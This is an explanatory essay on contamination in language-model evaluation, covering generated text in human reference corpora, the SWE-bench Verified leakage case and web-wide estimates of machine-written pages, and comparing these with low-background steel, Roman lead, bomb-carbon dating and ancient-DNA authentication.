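# Keeping Evaluation Text Free of Machine Writing and Benchmark Leakage

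## Two kinds of contamination and how far generated text has spread

In language model evaluation, contamination is the presence of text that makes a standard of comparison unreliable. Evaluators use the word for two problems. A collection meant to show how people write may contain text that a model wrote, or test questions, with or without their answers, may have reached a model before it is tested on them. The usual way of avoiding either problem tends to make the other more likely.

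A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Developers train it by running a very large collection of text, the training set, through the program and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training set. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived public web pages since 2008 and adds a snapshot about once a month. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), for example, describes a public training set of 15 trillion tokens, made by extracting text from 96 of these snapshots, removing duplicates and filtering the rest. A narrower selection of educational text contains 1.3 trillion tokens.

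A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which makes the scores of different models comparable. A reference corpus is a body of text that model evaluators use as a standard of comparison or a source of test items.

Some evaluators measure how human a model's writing is by comparing it with a reference corpus, so their results depend on people having written that corpus. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI prose, compares the paragraph rhythm and stock constructions in models' answers with those in human writing from the same broad medium. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that all nine models they tested used more rare word sequences than human writers and more often gave an inanimate subject a verb that normally goes with a living one.

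Generated text is text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote, and a detector is a program or model that judges whether a text is generated. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly labels as generated. Detectors need reference corpora too, because measuring this rate requires text that people certainly wrote. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) took theirs from 10,000 websites that Common Crawl had archived in October 2014. A detector's miss rate is the share of generated texts that it wrongly passes as human. No detector has a miss rate of zero everywhere, so a corpus filtered with one still contains some generated text. The share that remains is the corpus's residual contamination.

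Then there are human baselines, meaning figures for what people normally do, and here it is easy to see what generated text does to a corpus. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center in Washington, counted em dashes on web pages published since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They found 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11.2 in early 2026. An evaluator who took the 2026 pages for human writing would set the human rate about twice as high as one who took the 2023 pages, and a model with a taste for dashes would come out looking more human than it is. (People may also have picked up the habit from chatbots, in which case part of the rise is real human usage. The counts alone can't separate the two.)

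The error is easy to calculate if the generated text in the corpus resembles the output of the model under test. Suppose a feature has rate *h* in human writing and rate *g* in the model's output, and a share *c* of the corpus is generated. The feature's rate in the corpus is then *h* + *c*(*g* − *h*), so the measured gap between the model and the corpus is (1 − *c*)(*g* − *h*) instead of *g* − *h*. At 10% generated text the gap shrinks by a tenth, and at 35% by more than a third.

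### A benchmark that leaked

Benchmark leakage occurs when test items or their answers reach a model, in training or during the test, so that its score overstates its ability. The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request filed on the code-sharing site GitHub. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model gets the issue and the project's code, investigates, and changes the code, and automatic tests then check the result. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version, with three engineers assigned to each problem. Scores on the set became a standard part of announcements of new models.

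OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company used its model GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem and could change its approach as it went. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Given little more than a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

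OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that isn't explicitly mentioned in the problem statement, so a programmer who had never seen the fix could repair the fault properly and still fail. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had information from the project's release notes, including roughly which version introduced the parameter.

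That task also has a second defect, separate from leakage. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, all ones that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those 138. The two defects compound each other, because when a test demands something the problem statement omits, a model that has seen the answer has an advantage that skill can't make up for.

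The evidence that leakage happened is strong, but the evidence about its effect on scores is much weaker. The leading score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. But the article gives examples of leaked tasks rather than a count, so it's hard to tell how many points of a top score came from memory. GPT-5 could also see the correct fixes while asking its questions, so OpenAI needed another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

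Leakage can also happen during a test. A model asked to fix an issue in a software project could look up the human solution if it has access to the project's later history. Epoch AI therefore deletes all project history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access while its evaluations run.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, since the same kind of questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of leakage there. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken, a flaw separate from leakage that also makes the benchmark a poor measure.

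### Why the two requirements conflict

An easy way to get text that no model wrote is to use text from before ChatGPT's release. Language models existed earlier, but few people published text written with them. Archives can establish a text's existence bound, the date by which the text is known to have existed. A page in a 2014 Common Crawl snapshot existed in 2014, whatever date is printed on it. But developers have had years to collect the same pages, and their training sets contain many of them.

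The obvious source of test items that a model has not seen is text newer than its training cutoff, but a model may have written that text. Sealing text (keeping it from the public and from model developers) prevents leakage for as long as the seal holds, but it doesn't ensure that a person wrote the text.

| | Public text | Sealed text |
|---|---|---|
| **Old** (before ChatGPT) | Escapes generated text. Exposed to leakage. | Escapes both, but is scarce: unpublished letters, records nobody has scanned. |
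| **New** | Exposed to generated text. Escapes leakage only for models with an earlier training cutoff. | Escapes leakage. Exposed to generated text unless someone controls how it is written. |

Old sealed text, such as unopened letters, may be the solution for a few purposes, but there is little of it, and it can't be used to test present-day programming. A test whose items stay sealed, whether old or new, is called a held-out test. Old public text avoids leakage in one special case, when the model being tested is a vintage model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen historical date.

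The conflict matters even for tasks that seem to need only one kind of clean text. Old text can be a poor choice for calibrating a detector, even though people wrote it, because language models may have memorized it. He and Govindan used a detector called Binoculars, which uses language models to measure how predictable a text is, and text that those models have memorized is very predictable. Their system wrongly classed some websites from 2014 as machine-written, including one that hosts the Bible.

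### How much of the web is generated

The risk of using new text depends on how much of it is generated. Published figures run from a tenth to a half, and most of them come from careful work. Besides the Pew study and *DeGenTWeb*, two papers tried to cover the web at large. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined more than five million pages in all languages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked at pages as they first appeared in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public archive of old versions of web pages. In the table, Pangram is a company that makes detectors, and Open Pangram is its freely available model.

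| Study | Sample | Detector | What counts as generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, July 2026 | Open Pangram | Pages scoring at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (generated) | 10% of all pages; 35% of dated pages newer than ChatGPT |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, January 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | Pages with generated or AI-edited text, after correction for detector errors | 24% of pages in August 2026; 32.8% of English-only pages |
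| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025 | Pangram v3 | Pages whose longest paragraph is generated or AI-assisted | About 35% of new pages by mid-2025 |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 English-language sites from Common Crawl, 2020 to July 2026 | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | Whole sites whose informative prose is mostly generated | 20.9% of sites archived January to July 2026 |

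Much of the variation between estimates comes from whether a study counts all pages or only new ones. A crawl collects whatever is online that day, including pages unchanged since 2009. Pew's 10% figure covers this mix of old and new pages, while its 35% figure covers only pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The two figures are consistent if such pages make up a little under 30% of the crawl.

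The higher Pew figure is less reliable than the lower one because it depends on pages that carry a publication date in their code. Only 10% to 15% of pages do, according to Pew Research Center's methodology notes, so out of 10,000 pages the figure can rest on 1,500 at most, and those are not a random selection. Blog and news software tends to add dates automatically, while a plumber's home page usually has none. Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% using a different method, which is some reassurance, but they had to approximate dates too, using each page's first capture in the Wayback Machine. A page may have been written long before its first capture, so some of their "new" pages are probably older human ones, in which case the true share among new pages was higher.

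The share rises again when only articles are counted. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports on a sample of 55,400 English articles and listicles that Graphite, a search-marketing firm, drew from Common Crawl. Mostly AI-generated pieces made up 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and the share has stayed around half since early 2025.

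That plateau seems to conflict with Visokay and colleagues' finding that the rise is speeding up. They estimate that the generated share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The two findings are partly compatible, because a constant generated share of new pages still raises the share of all pages as old pages disappear and new ones are added. But this would not by itself make the rise faster. Either people are publishing new pages more quickly, or the growth has moved to pages that are not articles, such as shop descriptions and small firms' sites. The second explanation fits Visokay and colleagues' findings on where the growth occurs.

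### Two counts of the same archive

The oddest disagreement is between Pew and Visokay and colleagues over how common generated text is on English pages. Both used Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl, taken a month apart, but one study reports 10% and the other 32.8%.

Different denominators explain part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which was 58% of the captures in the archive, while Pew describes no such minimum. If none of the shorter pages contain generated text, 32.8% of the longer pages is about 19% of all English pages. If Pew's English pages also include bilingual ones, for which Visokay and colleagues estimate a rate of 20.2%, the figure falls to about 16%, still well above 10%.

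The text given to the detector also differed. Pew used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which keep menus, footers and cookie notices along with the prose. Visokay and colleagues first stripped each page down to its main text. This sort of preparation also affected the method of He and Govindan, which missed up to 13.7% of machine-written sites on English pages with no further filtering, and about 1.5% after they removed short pages, pages without real prose and pages that mostly repeat other pages on the site.

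Finally, Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, without adjustment. Visokay and colleagues used labeled texts and crawls from before 2022 to estimate how often their detectors err, then corrected for both false positives and misses. In Pew's data, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, which Pew attributes to false positives. That error is small compared with 10%, so misses and diluted text more likely explain the remaining gap. The higher figure is probably the better guide for an evaluator collecting prose from the web, since most pages that would go into a corpus have a decent amount of text.

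### Pages, sites and tokens

He and Govindan's 20.9% is a share of websites, and it doesn't count sites where people wrote most of the pages. They call it a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. They got 2.0% when they ran the same method on websites from late 2022.

Developers measure training sets in tokens, but none of these studies counts them, and shares of pages don't convert into shares of tokens because pages vary in length. If people wrote nine pages of 200 words each and a model wrote one page of 2,000 words, generated text would be on 10% of the pages but make up 53% of the words. If the generated page were instead shorter than the human ones, the share of pages would overstate the share of words.

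Filtering also changes the share of generated text. Developers discard most of the pages they crawl. He and Govindan applied a filter designed for training data, along with tests for language, length and repetition, to 50 million archived pages, and about a fifth passed. The filter removes pages with few ordinary English words, heavy repetition or lines that lack closing punctuation. Generated prose seldom has these faults, which are common on human-written pages. The generated share should therefore be higher in a filtered training set than in the raw crawl, unless the developer also runs a detector.

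### Where it concentrates

Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from sites that are themselves widely linked. In August 2026, generated text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most connected group, which includes Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, whose sites belong to small businesses, local clubs and private individuals. The two least connected groups hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the increase in generated text since December 2021.

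The gap between languages is about as wide, at nearly 16 percentage points, up from less than one in early 2023. The estimate for pages with no English is 17.0%, about half the estimate for English-only pages.

Visokay and colleagues' estimates also vary by domain: 29.5% for .com pages, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. Pew's levels for early 2026 are far lower (9.4%, 4.6%, 1.0% and 0.8%), but in both studies the .com level is about twice the .org level, and .edu and .gov are much lower still. The differences remain when Visokay and colleagues compare pages with the same language, length and connectedness, although for .edu and .gov that comparison relies on the model's predictions for kinds of pages that hardly exist on those domains.

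He and Govindan find that mostly generated sites are more likely than other sites to sell goods and services, and less likely to belong to a person or an organization. Many share an owner with other such sites. When the researchers searched Bing for 10,000 titles from the how-to site wikiHow during 2025, the top 20 results included at least one of these sites in about two-thirds of searches. Newspapers seem less affected. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American papers in the summer of 2025, in which about 9% showed AI use, mostly in small local outlets.

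Generated pages also differ in content from the human ones around them, so they skew a corpus. Dolezal and colleagues found that generated or AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about double that of the rest. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the amount of generated text and uniformity of style, but they had only 33 monthly samples and measured style crudely, by overlapping three-letter sequences.

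An evaluator who needs recent text can lower the risk by collecting it from university and government sites, or in languages other than English. But that text would be a poor standard for judging a chatbot's casual conversation in English, because it would reflect institutional writing or another language.

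## How physicists find and certify uncontaminated material

Collectors of text from before ChatGPT often compare it with low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosion in 1945. Physicists can now get new steel that is clean enough for most purposes, and they measure any metal, old or new, before accepting it as clean. The usual story, that fallout from nuclear tests spoiled all later steel and so physicists salvaged old warships to build their instruments, is only partly true.

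### Steel and fallout

A radiation detector counts the decays of radioactive atoms. Some counts always come from sources other than the sample, such as cosmic rays, the walls or the detector's parts, and physicists call these the background. A thick metal shield blocks most outside radiation, but radioactive atoms in the shield also add counts. This mattered early on to laboratories that measure small amounts of radioactive material inside people's bodies. Lynch (2007) explains in *A Historically Significant Shield for In Vivo Measurements* that many US Department of Energy sites built their counting rooms from steel made before the Second World War. One such room has about 30 centimeters of hull plating from the scrapped battleship USS Indiana, according to Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors*.

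Nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive dust around the world, including cobalt-60, which has a half-life (the time in which half of the atoms decay) of 5.3 years. Blast furnaces make iron from ore using large amounts of hot air, which can carry in the dust. Sandia National Laboratories' *60Co Contamination in Iron and Steel* (2013) explains that cobalt stays in the metal because it bonds much as iron does, whereas cesium-137 ends up in the furnace dust and radium-226 in the slag.

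Most modern plants then blow oxygen onto the molten iron to turn it into steel. Science Focus' *Why WWII shipwrecks could soon help solve a cosmic mystery* attributes the contamination to this oxygen, while Sandia National Laboratories considers it free of cobalt-60. Sandia's view seems more plausible, since cobalt travels on solid particles, which separating oxygen from air should remove. But the iron may already have been contaminated in the blast furnace.

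It's less clear how much fallout reached the steel. Between 1964 and 1969, Rodriguez-Pasqués, Steinberg and colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards measured some 200 steel samples (*Low-Level Radioactivity Measurements on Aluminum, Steel and Copper*). Some came from railroad rails, which are usually stamped with their year of production. They found no jump in radioactivity in the years of heavy fallout. A few samples from Argentina, where fallout was five to ten times lower, were much like the North American ones. The researchers concluded that the contamination was probably natural and came from the ores or other raw materials.

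This is good evidence against a large effect, but the instruments couldn't have detected a small one. The researchers' lowest estimates for steel were around 740 millibecquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one decay per second), and steel with a hundredth of that radioactivity can be too radioactive for a modern dark-matter experiment.

Demand for old steel fell after the main nuclear powers stopped testing in the atmosphere. Fallout peaked in 1963 and has since dropped by more than 95%, according to Science Focus. Only about one in 4,000 of the cobalt-60 atoms released that year is left. Sandia National Laboratories no longer considers fallout a significant source of cobalt-60 in steel. Most of this cobalt-60 now comes from scrap, because steelmakers sometimes accidentally melt down lost medical or industrial radiation sources. In 1983, one such accident at the Auburn Steel Company contaminated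 more than 100 tons of steel.

Avoiding scrap is therefore a good way to make clean steel today. *Low Background Stainless Steel for the Pressure Vessel* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers made steel for the liquid-xenon container in PandaX-II, a dark-matter experiment in China. They tested eight steels from the open market, which contained 6 to 75 millibecquerels of cobalt-60 per kilogram, and rejected them all. Then they worked with a metals institute to make steel from pure iron and refined nickel and chromium. They checked the log to make sure nobody had melted cobalt in the crucible, and rinsed the crucible with molten iron. The 18-kilogram trial ingot contained less than about 0.5 millibecquerels of cobalt-60 per kilogram. When they scaled up to three tons with the same ingredients and procedure, the steel was somewhat more radioactive, and they could not work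 out why. They had to measure it again to know that it was still clean enough to use.

### Ancient lead

Radioactive contamination in lead comes from the ore rather than from bombs. Lead ore contains uranium, which decays through a chain of elements that includes lead-210, a radioactive form of lead. Refining removes most of the uranium but not the lead-210, because it is chemically the same as the rest of the lead. After refining, the lead-210 decays with a half-life of 22.3 years, and almost nothing replaces it.

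If lead starts with activity *A*₀ and the half-life is *T*, its activity after time *t* is

*A* = *A*₀ × (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

For lead refined 2,000 years ago, *t*/*T* is 2,000/22.3, or about 90 half-lives, and the fraction left is about 10⁻²⁷. Modern lead has an activity of tens to hundreds of becquerels per kilogram. At 100 becquerels, a kilogram contains about 100 billion atoms of lead-210, so the chance that any of them remain after 2,000 years is negligible. Activity falls from 100 becquerels per kilogram to one millibecquerel in about 370 years, so by this calculation lead refined in the 1650s would also be clean enough.

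CUORE, an experiment in Italy that looks for a hypothetical kind of nuclear decay, has a shield made of Roman lead. In *A rapid low-background assay of 210Pb in archaeological lead*, Consonni, Clemenza and colleagues (2026) trace the metal to a shipwreck near the island of Mal di Ventre, off Sardinia. Physicists plan to use the same lead to grow crystals for another detector, RES-NOVA.

### Why age is not enough

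The decay calculation only works if the metal gains no new lead-210. Any uranium left in the metal keeps producing it, and so does radon, a radioactive gas in ordinary air that can contaminate old lead during remelting. Pattavina, Beeman and colleagues (2019), in *Radiopurity of an archeological Roman Lead cryogenic detector*, mention crystals made from 2,000-year-old Roman lead that had hundreds of millibecquerels of lead-210 per kilogram, much of it new, because their makers had not fully controlled the growing process.

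Physicists assay the material by measuring its radioactivity. Pattavina and colleagues cut 10 grams from a Roman ingot and made the piece itself into a detector. Near absolute zero, a single decay warms the metal enough for a sensor to register it. They looked for polonium-210, which forms as lead-210 decays and releases a characteristic energy of about 5.4 million electronvolts when it decays in turn. In 229 hours they recorded four events near that energy, and three in the neighboring energy ranges used to estimate the background.

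Four against an expected three is no evidence of polonium, but it doesn't prove that there is none. With counts this low, up to 5.6 real polonium decays are compatible with the data at 90% confidence. The researchers estimated that their event selection kept 95% of real decays, so the highest activity compatible with the result is

5.6 / (0.01 kg × 824,400 s × 0.95) ≈ 0.000715 becquerels per kilogram

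They reported the result as an upper limit, "less than 715 microbecquerels per kilogram." That allows for about 700,000 atoms of lead-210 in each kilogram, where the decay formula predicts none. The limit is much higher than the prediction because the instrument was not sensitive enough to rule out smaller amounts, but it holds even if the lead's history is not what people think it is.

Consonni and colleagues used a cheaper method on the CUORE lead. They dissolved less than a gram of it in acid and mixed it with a liquid that gives off a flash of light at each decay. They added known amounts of lead-210 to other samples to find what share of decays their counter registered. The smallest activity they could detect is proportional to the random fluctuation in the background, divided by the sample's mass, the share of decays registered and the counting time. The fluctuation grows with the square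 root of the time, so halving the detection limit takes four times as long. One sample's lead-210 activity was below 239 millibecquerels per kilogram according to 7 days of counting, and below 93 according to 44 days. They measured about 67,000 millibecquerels per kilogram in modern lead from another experiment, OPERA, on the same instrument, which shows that the method detects lead-210 when it is present.

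The figure of 93 also depends on the assumption that the sample's lead-210 activity equaled its polonium-210 activity, which the researchers counted. The two are normally equal in old metal, but in the OPERA sample the polonium activity was only about 40% of the lead-210 activity, because some polonium was lost when the researchers dissolved the metal. If the Roman sample lost as much, its limit should be nearer 230. Their direct limit on lead-210, which doesn't need the assumption, was 286.

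### Blanks, cosmic rays and cross-checks

An assay also needs a blank, which is a measurement of something that should contain none of the contaminant. Rodriguez-Pasqués and colleagues used their cleanest pieces of metal as blanks because these gave lower counts than an empty counter. The metal was probably shielding the detector from radiation in the sample holder. They reported everything relative to these blanks, but this method subtracts any contamination in the blanks from every other result.

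For the most sensitive work, laboratories put their counters deep underground, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. The *Snowmass2021 Cosmic Frontier White Paper* (2022) estimates that about 90 germanium detectors worldwide screen materials for such work. Commercial detectors can measure down to about one millibecquerel per kilogram, and some custom-built ones down to microbecquerels. Because groups analyze their data differently, Laubenstein and Lawson (2020), in *Low Background Radiation Detection Techniques and Mitigation of Radioactive Backgrounds*, describe a plan to send the same calibration sources to many laboratories without disclosing the contents. The laboratories would keep their results confidential until all had finished.

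Clean material can also become contaminated after it has passed a test. Copper is naturally very pure, but cosmic rays make some of its atoms radioactive if it stays above ground. The team behind the Majorana Demonstrator, an experiment 4,850 feet underground in South Dakota, therefore produced copper and machined parts there. *The Majorana Parts Tracking Database* (2015) describes how the team logged the storage and transport of every part to estimate its exposure to cosmic rays. The team also used these records to distinguish underground copper from commercial copper, which looks the same.

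Even so, the finished detector had a much higher background than the team had projected from assays of its materials. They expected fewer than 2.5 counts per tonne per year in the energy range of interest. *The Majorana Demonstrator experiment's construction, commissioning, and performance* (Abgrall, Aguayo and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured rate of 16.6, and the team was still investigating the cause. This was among the lowest backgrounds that any experiment of its kind has achieved, but testing the parts had not been enough to predict the background of the assembled detector.

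### Bomb carbon and forged paintings

Bomb tests also left a marker useful for dating. Plants and animals take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, while they are alive. After they die, the carbon-14 decays with a half-life of about 5,700 years, so the amount left shows roughly how long ago they died. Laboratories give radiocarbon ages in years "before present," with the present fixed by convention at 1950 so that published ages don't go out of date.

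Material from after 1950 needs different treatment, because neutrons from nuclear explosions turned nitrogen in the air into extra carbon-14. Objects made after 1963 contain significantly more of it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Cold War Nuclear Bomb Tests Helping Researchers Identify Art Forgeries*. Oil paint contains plant oil, so a modern forgery can contain the extra carbon-14 even if it looks centuries old.

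Hendriks and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating*, tested a painting dated 1866, using one canvas fiber and a paint chip of less than 200 micrograms. Lopatka's *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art* reports that the canvas dated from between the late 1600s and the mid-1900s. But the oil in the paint came from after 1950, so the forger had painted on a reused canvas. Dating only the canvas would not have revealed the forgery.

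Restoration can distort radiocarbon dates because synthetic resins used for retouching or varnishing can contaminate the paint, according to *Unexpected presence of 14C in inorganic pigment*. Resins made from petroleum contain no carbon-14, so they make paint look older than it is and could mask the bomb carbon in a forgery. A lack of bomb carbon doesn't prove a painting is genuine, since a forgery from 1930 wouldn't have any either.

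### How well the comparison fits text

Text also has a dividing date, and in one way it is clearer than the one for steel. The National Bureau of Standards saw no jump in its dated steels, whereas the Pew study found a steep rise in flagged pages after ChatGPT's release. A new article at an old web address is like a new painting on a reused canvas, so an existence bound has to apply to the words themselves and not just to the page.

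Nearly all the cobalt-60 from the 1960s has decayed, but an article that a model wrote in 2023 will still be generated text in 2100. If everyone stopped publishing generated text tomorrow, its share of the web would fall only as people added new pages or old ones disappeared. People are still publishing it, so its share is growing.

Text also contains nothing that works like a radioactive atom. Polonium-210 releases the same energy wherever it comes from, so physicists know in advance which events to count. But a person and a model can write the same sentence. Apart from watermarks that some developers add, a detector can use only statistical patterns of style, which change with each new model. A detector calibrated on last year's models may therefore miss text from this year's, while a physicist who calibrates a counter with lead-210 can rely on lead-210 behaving the same way next year.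 As a result, an upper limit on the generated text in a corpus needs more assumptions than one for lead.

People can copy old text without limit, so thousands of evaluators can use the same archive, whereas a Roman ingot can shield only one experiment at a time. But unlike a steel shield, which works just as well when everyone knows about it, text becomes more likely to end up in training data each time someone publishes it. That makes it less useful as a source of test questions, though not as a sample of human writing.

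For benchmark leakage, copper is a better comparison than steel. Copper starts clean and gets worse with exposure at the surface, so the Majorana team kept it underground and logged every trip to the surface. Evaluators can similarly seal test items and record who has had access to them. Copper can recover underground as its radioactive atoms decay, but sealing a test item after it has leaked does not undo the leak.

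The PandaX steel is probably the most useful precedent for new text. Evaluators can commission writing under supervision, much as the physicists chose their own ingredients and watched over the furnace. But the physicists could also check the finished steel with a radiation counter. Evaluators can check finished text only with a machine-writing detector, so they have to rely much more on supervision.

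## How ancient-DNA researchers authenticate contaminated samples

Researchers who study ancient DNA often have only one bone, so they can't replace a contaminated sample the way physicists can replace steel that is too radioactive. Most ancient specimens contain contamination, meaning DNA that didn't come from the specimen itself. Researchers can set aside most microbial DNA by comparing the sequences with the genome of a related animal. Present-day human DNA in ancient human remains is much harder to deal with, because anyone who touches a bone can leave DNA nearly identical to what the researchers are looking for. They have therefore developed ways to show that some of a bone's DNA is old and to estimate how much is not.

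### The dinosaur and the Neanderthal

In 1994, Scott Woodward of Brigham Young University announced that he had extracted DNA from two bone fragments found in a Utah coal mine. He was 90% sure that the DNA came from a dinosaur, according to Time's *dino dna*. Researchers in Munich, led by Svante Pääbo, then found that the sequence was almost identical to a little-known piece of human DNA. Connor (1995) reported in *Doubts cast on dinosaur DNA claim* that Woodward had found no match for the sequence in any known living animal and still believed it came from a dinosaur.

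Building a family tree of related sequences, a routine test, would have caught the mistake. Alan Cooper, who headed an ancient-DNA center at Oxford, told Nicholls (2005), in *Ancient DNA Comes of Age*, that the tree would have grouped this sequence with mammals rather than with reptiles or birds.

The second failure came from a team that included Pääbo and knew the danger well. Green, Krause and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of one million base pairs of Neanderthal DNA*, described a 38,000-year-old bone as "exceptionally free of contamination" from modern humans. Another team published a smaller dataset from the same bone at the same time. Wall and Kim (2007), in *Inconsistencies in Neanderthal Genomic DNA Sequences*, analyzed both datasets with the same method. From the smaller dataset, they estimated that Neanderthals and the ancestors of modern Europeans split 325,000 years ago. Their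 estimate from Green and colleagues' data was 35,000 years ago, which is too recent because fossils show that Neanderthals were a distinct group at least 250,000 years ago.

Wall and Kim estimated the contamination from places in the genome where some people carry an original variant, shared with chimpanzees, and others a newer one. Modern human DNA had the newer variant at 37.0% of these places. The shortest fragments in the data, which they assumed to be truly Neanderthal, had it at 21.8%, and the data as a whole at 32.9%. If a share *c* of the data is modern, then

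32.9 = 37.0*c* + 21.8(1 − *c*), so *c* = (32.9 − 21.8) / (37.0 − 21.8) ≈ 73%

The 95% confidence interval ran from 51% to 97%. A second method gave 78%, with an interval from 70% to 88%.

Wall and Kim called these estimates very approximate, and one finding doesn't fit them well. So much fresh DNA should have lowered the number of apparent mutations caused by decay, but that number was about the same in both datasets. They suspected sequencing errors had made up the difference. Their best evidence for contamination comes from the long fragments. Old DNA breaks into short pieces, and the fragments longer than 100 bases (the letters of DNA) were closer to the standard human genome than two Hausa people from West Africa are to each other.

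Green and colleagues had tested for contamination, but only in the DNA of mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own genome. They found little there and assumed the rest of the DNA was clean too.

### Clean rooms, blanks and replication

By then researchers had a list of precautions. Cooper and Poinar (2000) published it in *Ancient DNA: Do It Right or Not at All*, a one-page letter to *Science*, and *The top 10 list* (Poinar, 2003) explained the precautions one by one. Several concern the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a few DNA molecules until there are enough to read. A trace of fresh DNA can easily swamp the old DNA in this reaction.

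1. Work in an isolated laboratory, preferably in a building where nobody does other genetic work.
2. Run blanks alongside the samples, and report every contaminated result.
3. Check that long stretches of DNA are harder to copy than short ones, as they should be if the DNA has decayed.
4. Count the starting molecules. With fewer than 1,000, it may be impossible to rule out stray contamination.
5. Repeat the result with the same extract and with new ones.
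6. Sequence ten individual copies from each PCR to see whether they come from a mixture.
7. Have an independent laboratory repeat the work on a separate sample of the specimen.
8. Check whether other molecules, such as amino acids, have also survived.
9. Look for DNA in animal bones found with the human remains.
10. Place the sequence in a family tree.

A blank goes through the same steps as a sample but contains only water and chemicals, so any DNA in it must come from the laboratory or its supplies. Poinar suggests running 20 blank reactions from time to time to record the background level of contamination. A clean blank doesn't rule out contamination, however, because some traces of contaminating DNA are copied only when a sample's DNA is also present.

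To guard against contamination outside the clean room, the team that published a draft Neanderthal genome in 2010 attached a short artificial sequence to every DNA fragment before it left the room. They later used only fragments that carried this tag (*Q&A: Who is H. sapiens really, and how do we know?*).

None of this helps if the bone is contaminated before it reaches the laboratory. Dead bone is up to half air and absorbs water easily, so washing it can carry modern DNA into the center. According to Nicholls, some archaeologists have licked bones to see how porous they were. *Re-inventing ancient human DNA* describes this earlier contamination as even harder to control than laboratory contamination.

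Replication is a good way to expose results that come from the surroundings rather than the specimen. In 2000, a team led by Russell Vreeland reported growing a bacterium that had been inside a salt crystal for 250 million years. Cooper's laboratory ran the same DNA test on dust from the top of Oxford's natural history museum and found sequences within the range of the supposedly ancient ones. Vreeland put the chance of a contaminant at one in a billion and rejected the idea that a bacterium must be modern because it resembles modern ones.

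But two laboratories can extract the same contaminant from the same bone. Tom Gilbert, another ancient-DNA researcher, gave Nicholls the example of a study of two Cro-Magnons, early modern humans from Europe. The study met all the criteria and found DNA much like that of people today. The DNA could be authentic, or someone could have contaminated the bones before the study began, and the paper gave no handling history to help a reader decide. Gilbert complained that reviewers used the criteria as a checklist. Cooper replied that judging each study on its own merits amounts to having no standards. Gilbert's example is a reason to add a criterion, a record of who has handled the bone, rather than to drop any.

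### How decay marks old DNA

DNA also changes with age in ways that researchers can measure. After death, enzymes and water break it into short fragments. Water also removes an amino group from cytosine (C), one of DNA's four bases, turning it into uracil, a base that fresh DNA normally lacks. When researchers copy a fragment for sequencing, the copying enzyme reads uracil as thymine (T), so the sequence shows a T where the original DNA had a C.

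Cytosines decay mostly near the ends of DNA fragments. The two strands of DNA protect each other, but a break often leaves one strand sticking out past the other, and cytosines on the exposed stretch decay faster. In *Patterns of damage in genomic DNA sequences from a Neandertal*, Briggs, Stenzel and colleagues (2007) found far more of the resulting changes than of other kinds in DNA from a Neanderthal, a mammoth and a cave bear. The rate can be 50 to 60 times higher at the ends, according to *No Ancient DNA Damage in Actinobacteria from the Neanderthal Bone*, which uses the absence of this damage as evidence that bacteria in the bone arrived recently.

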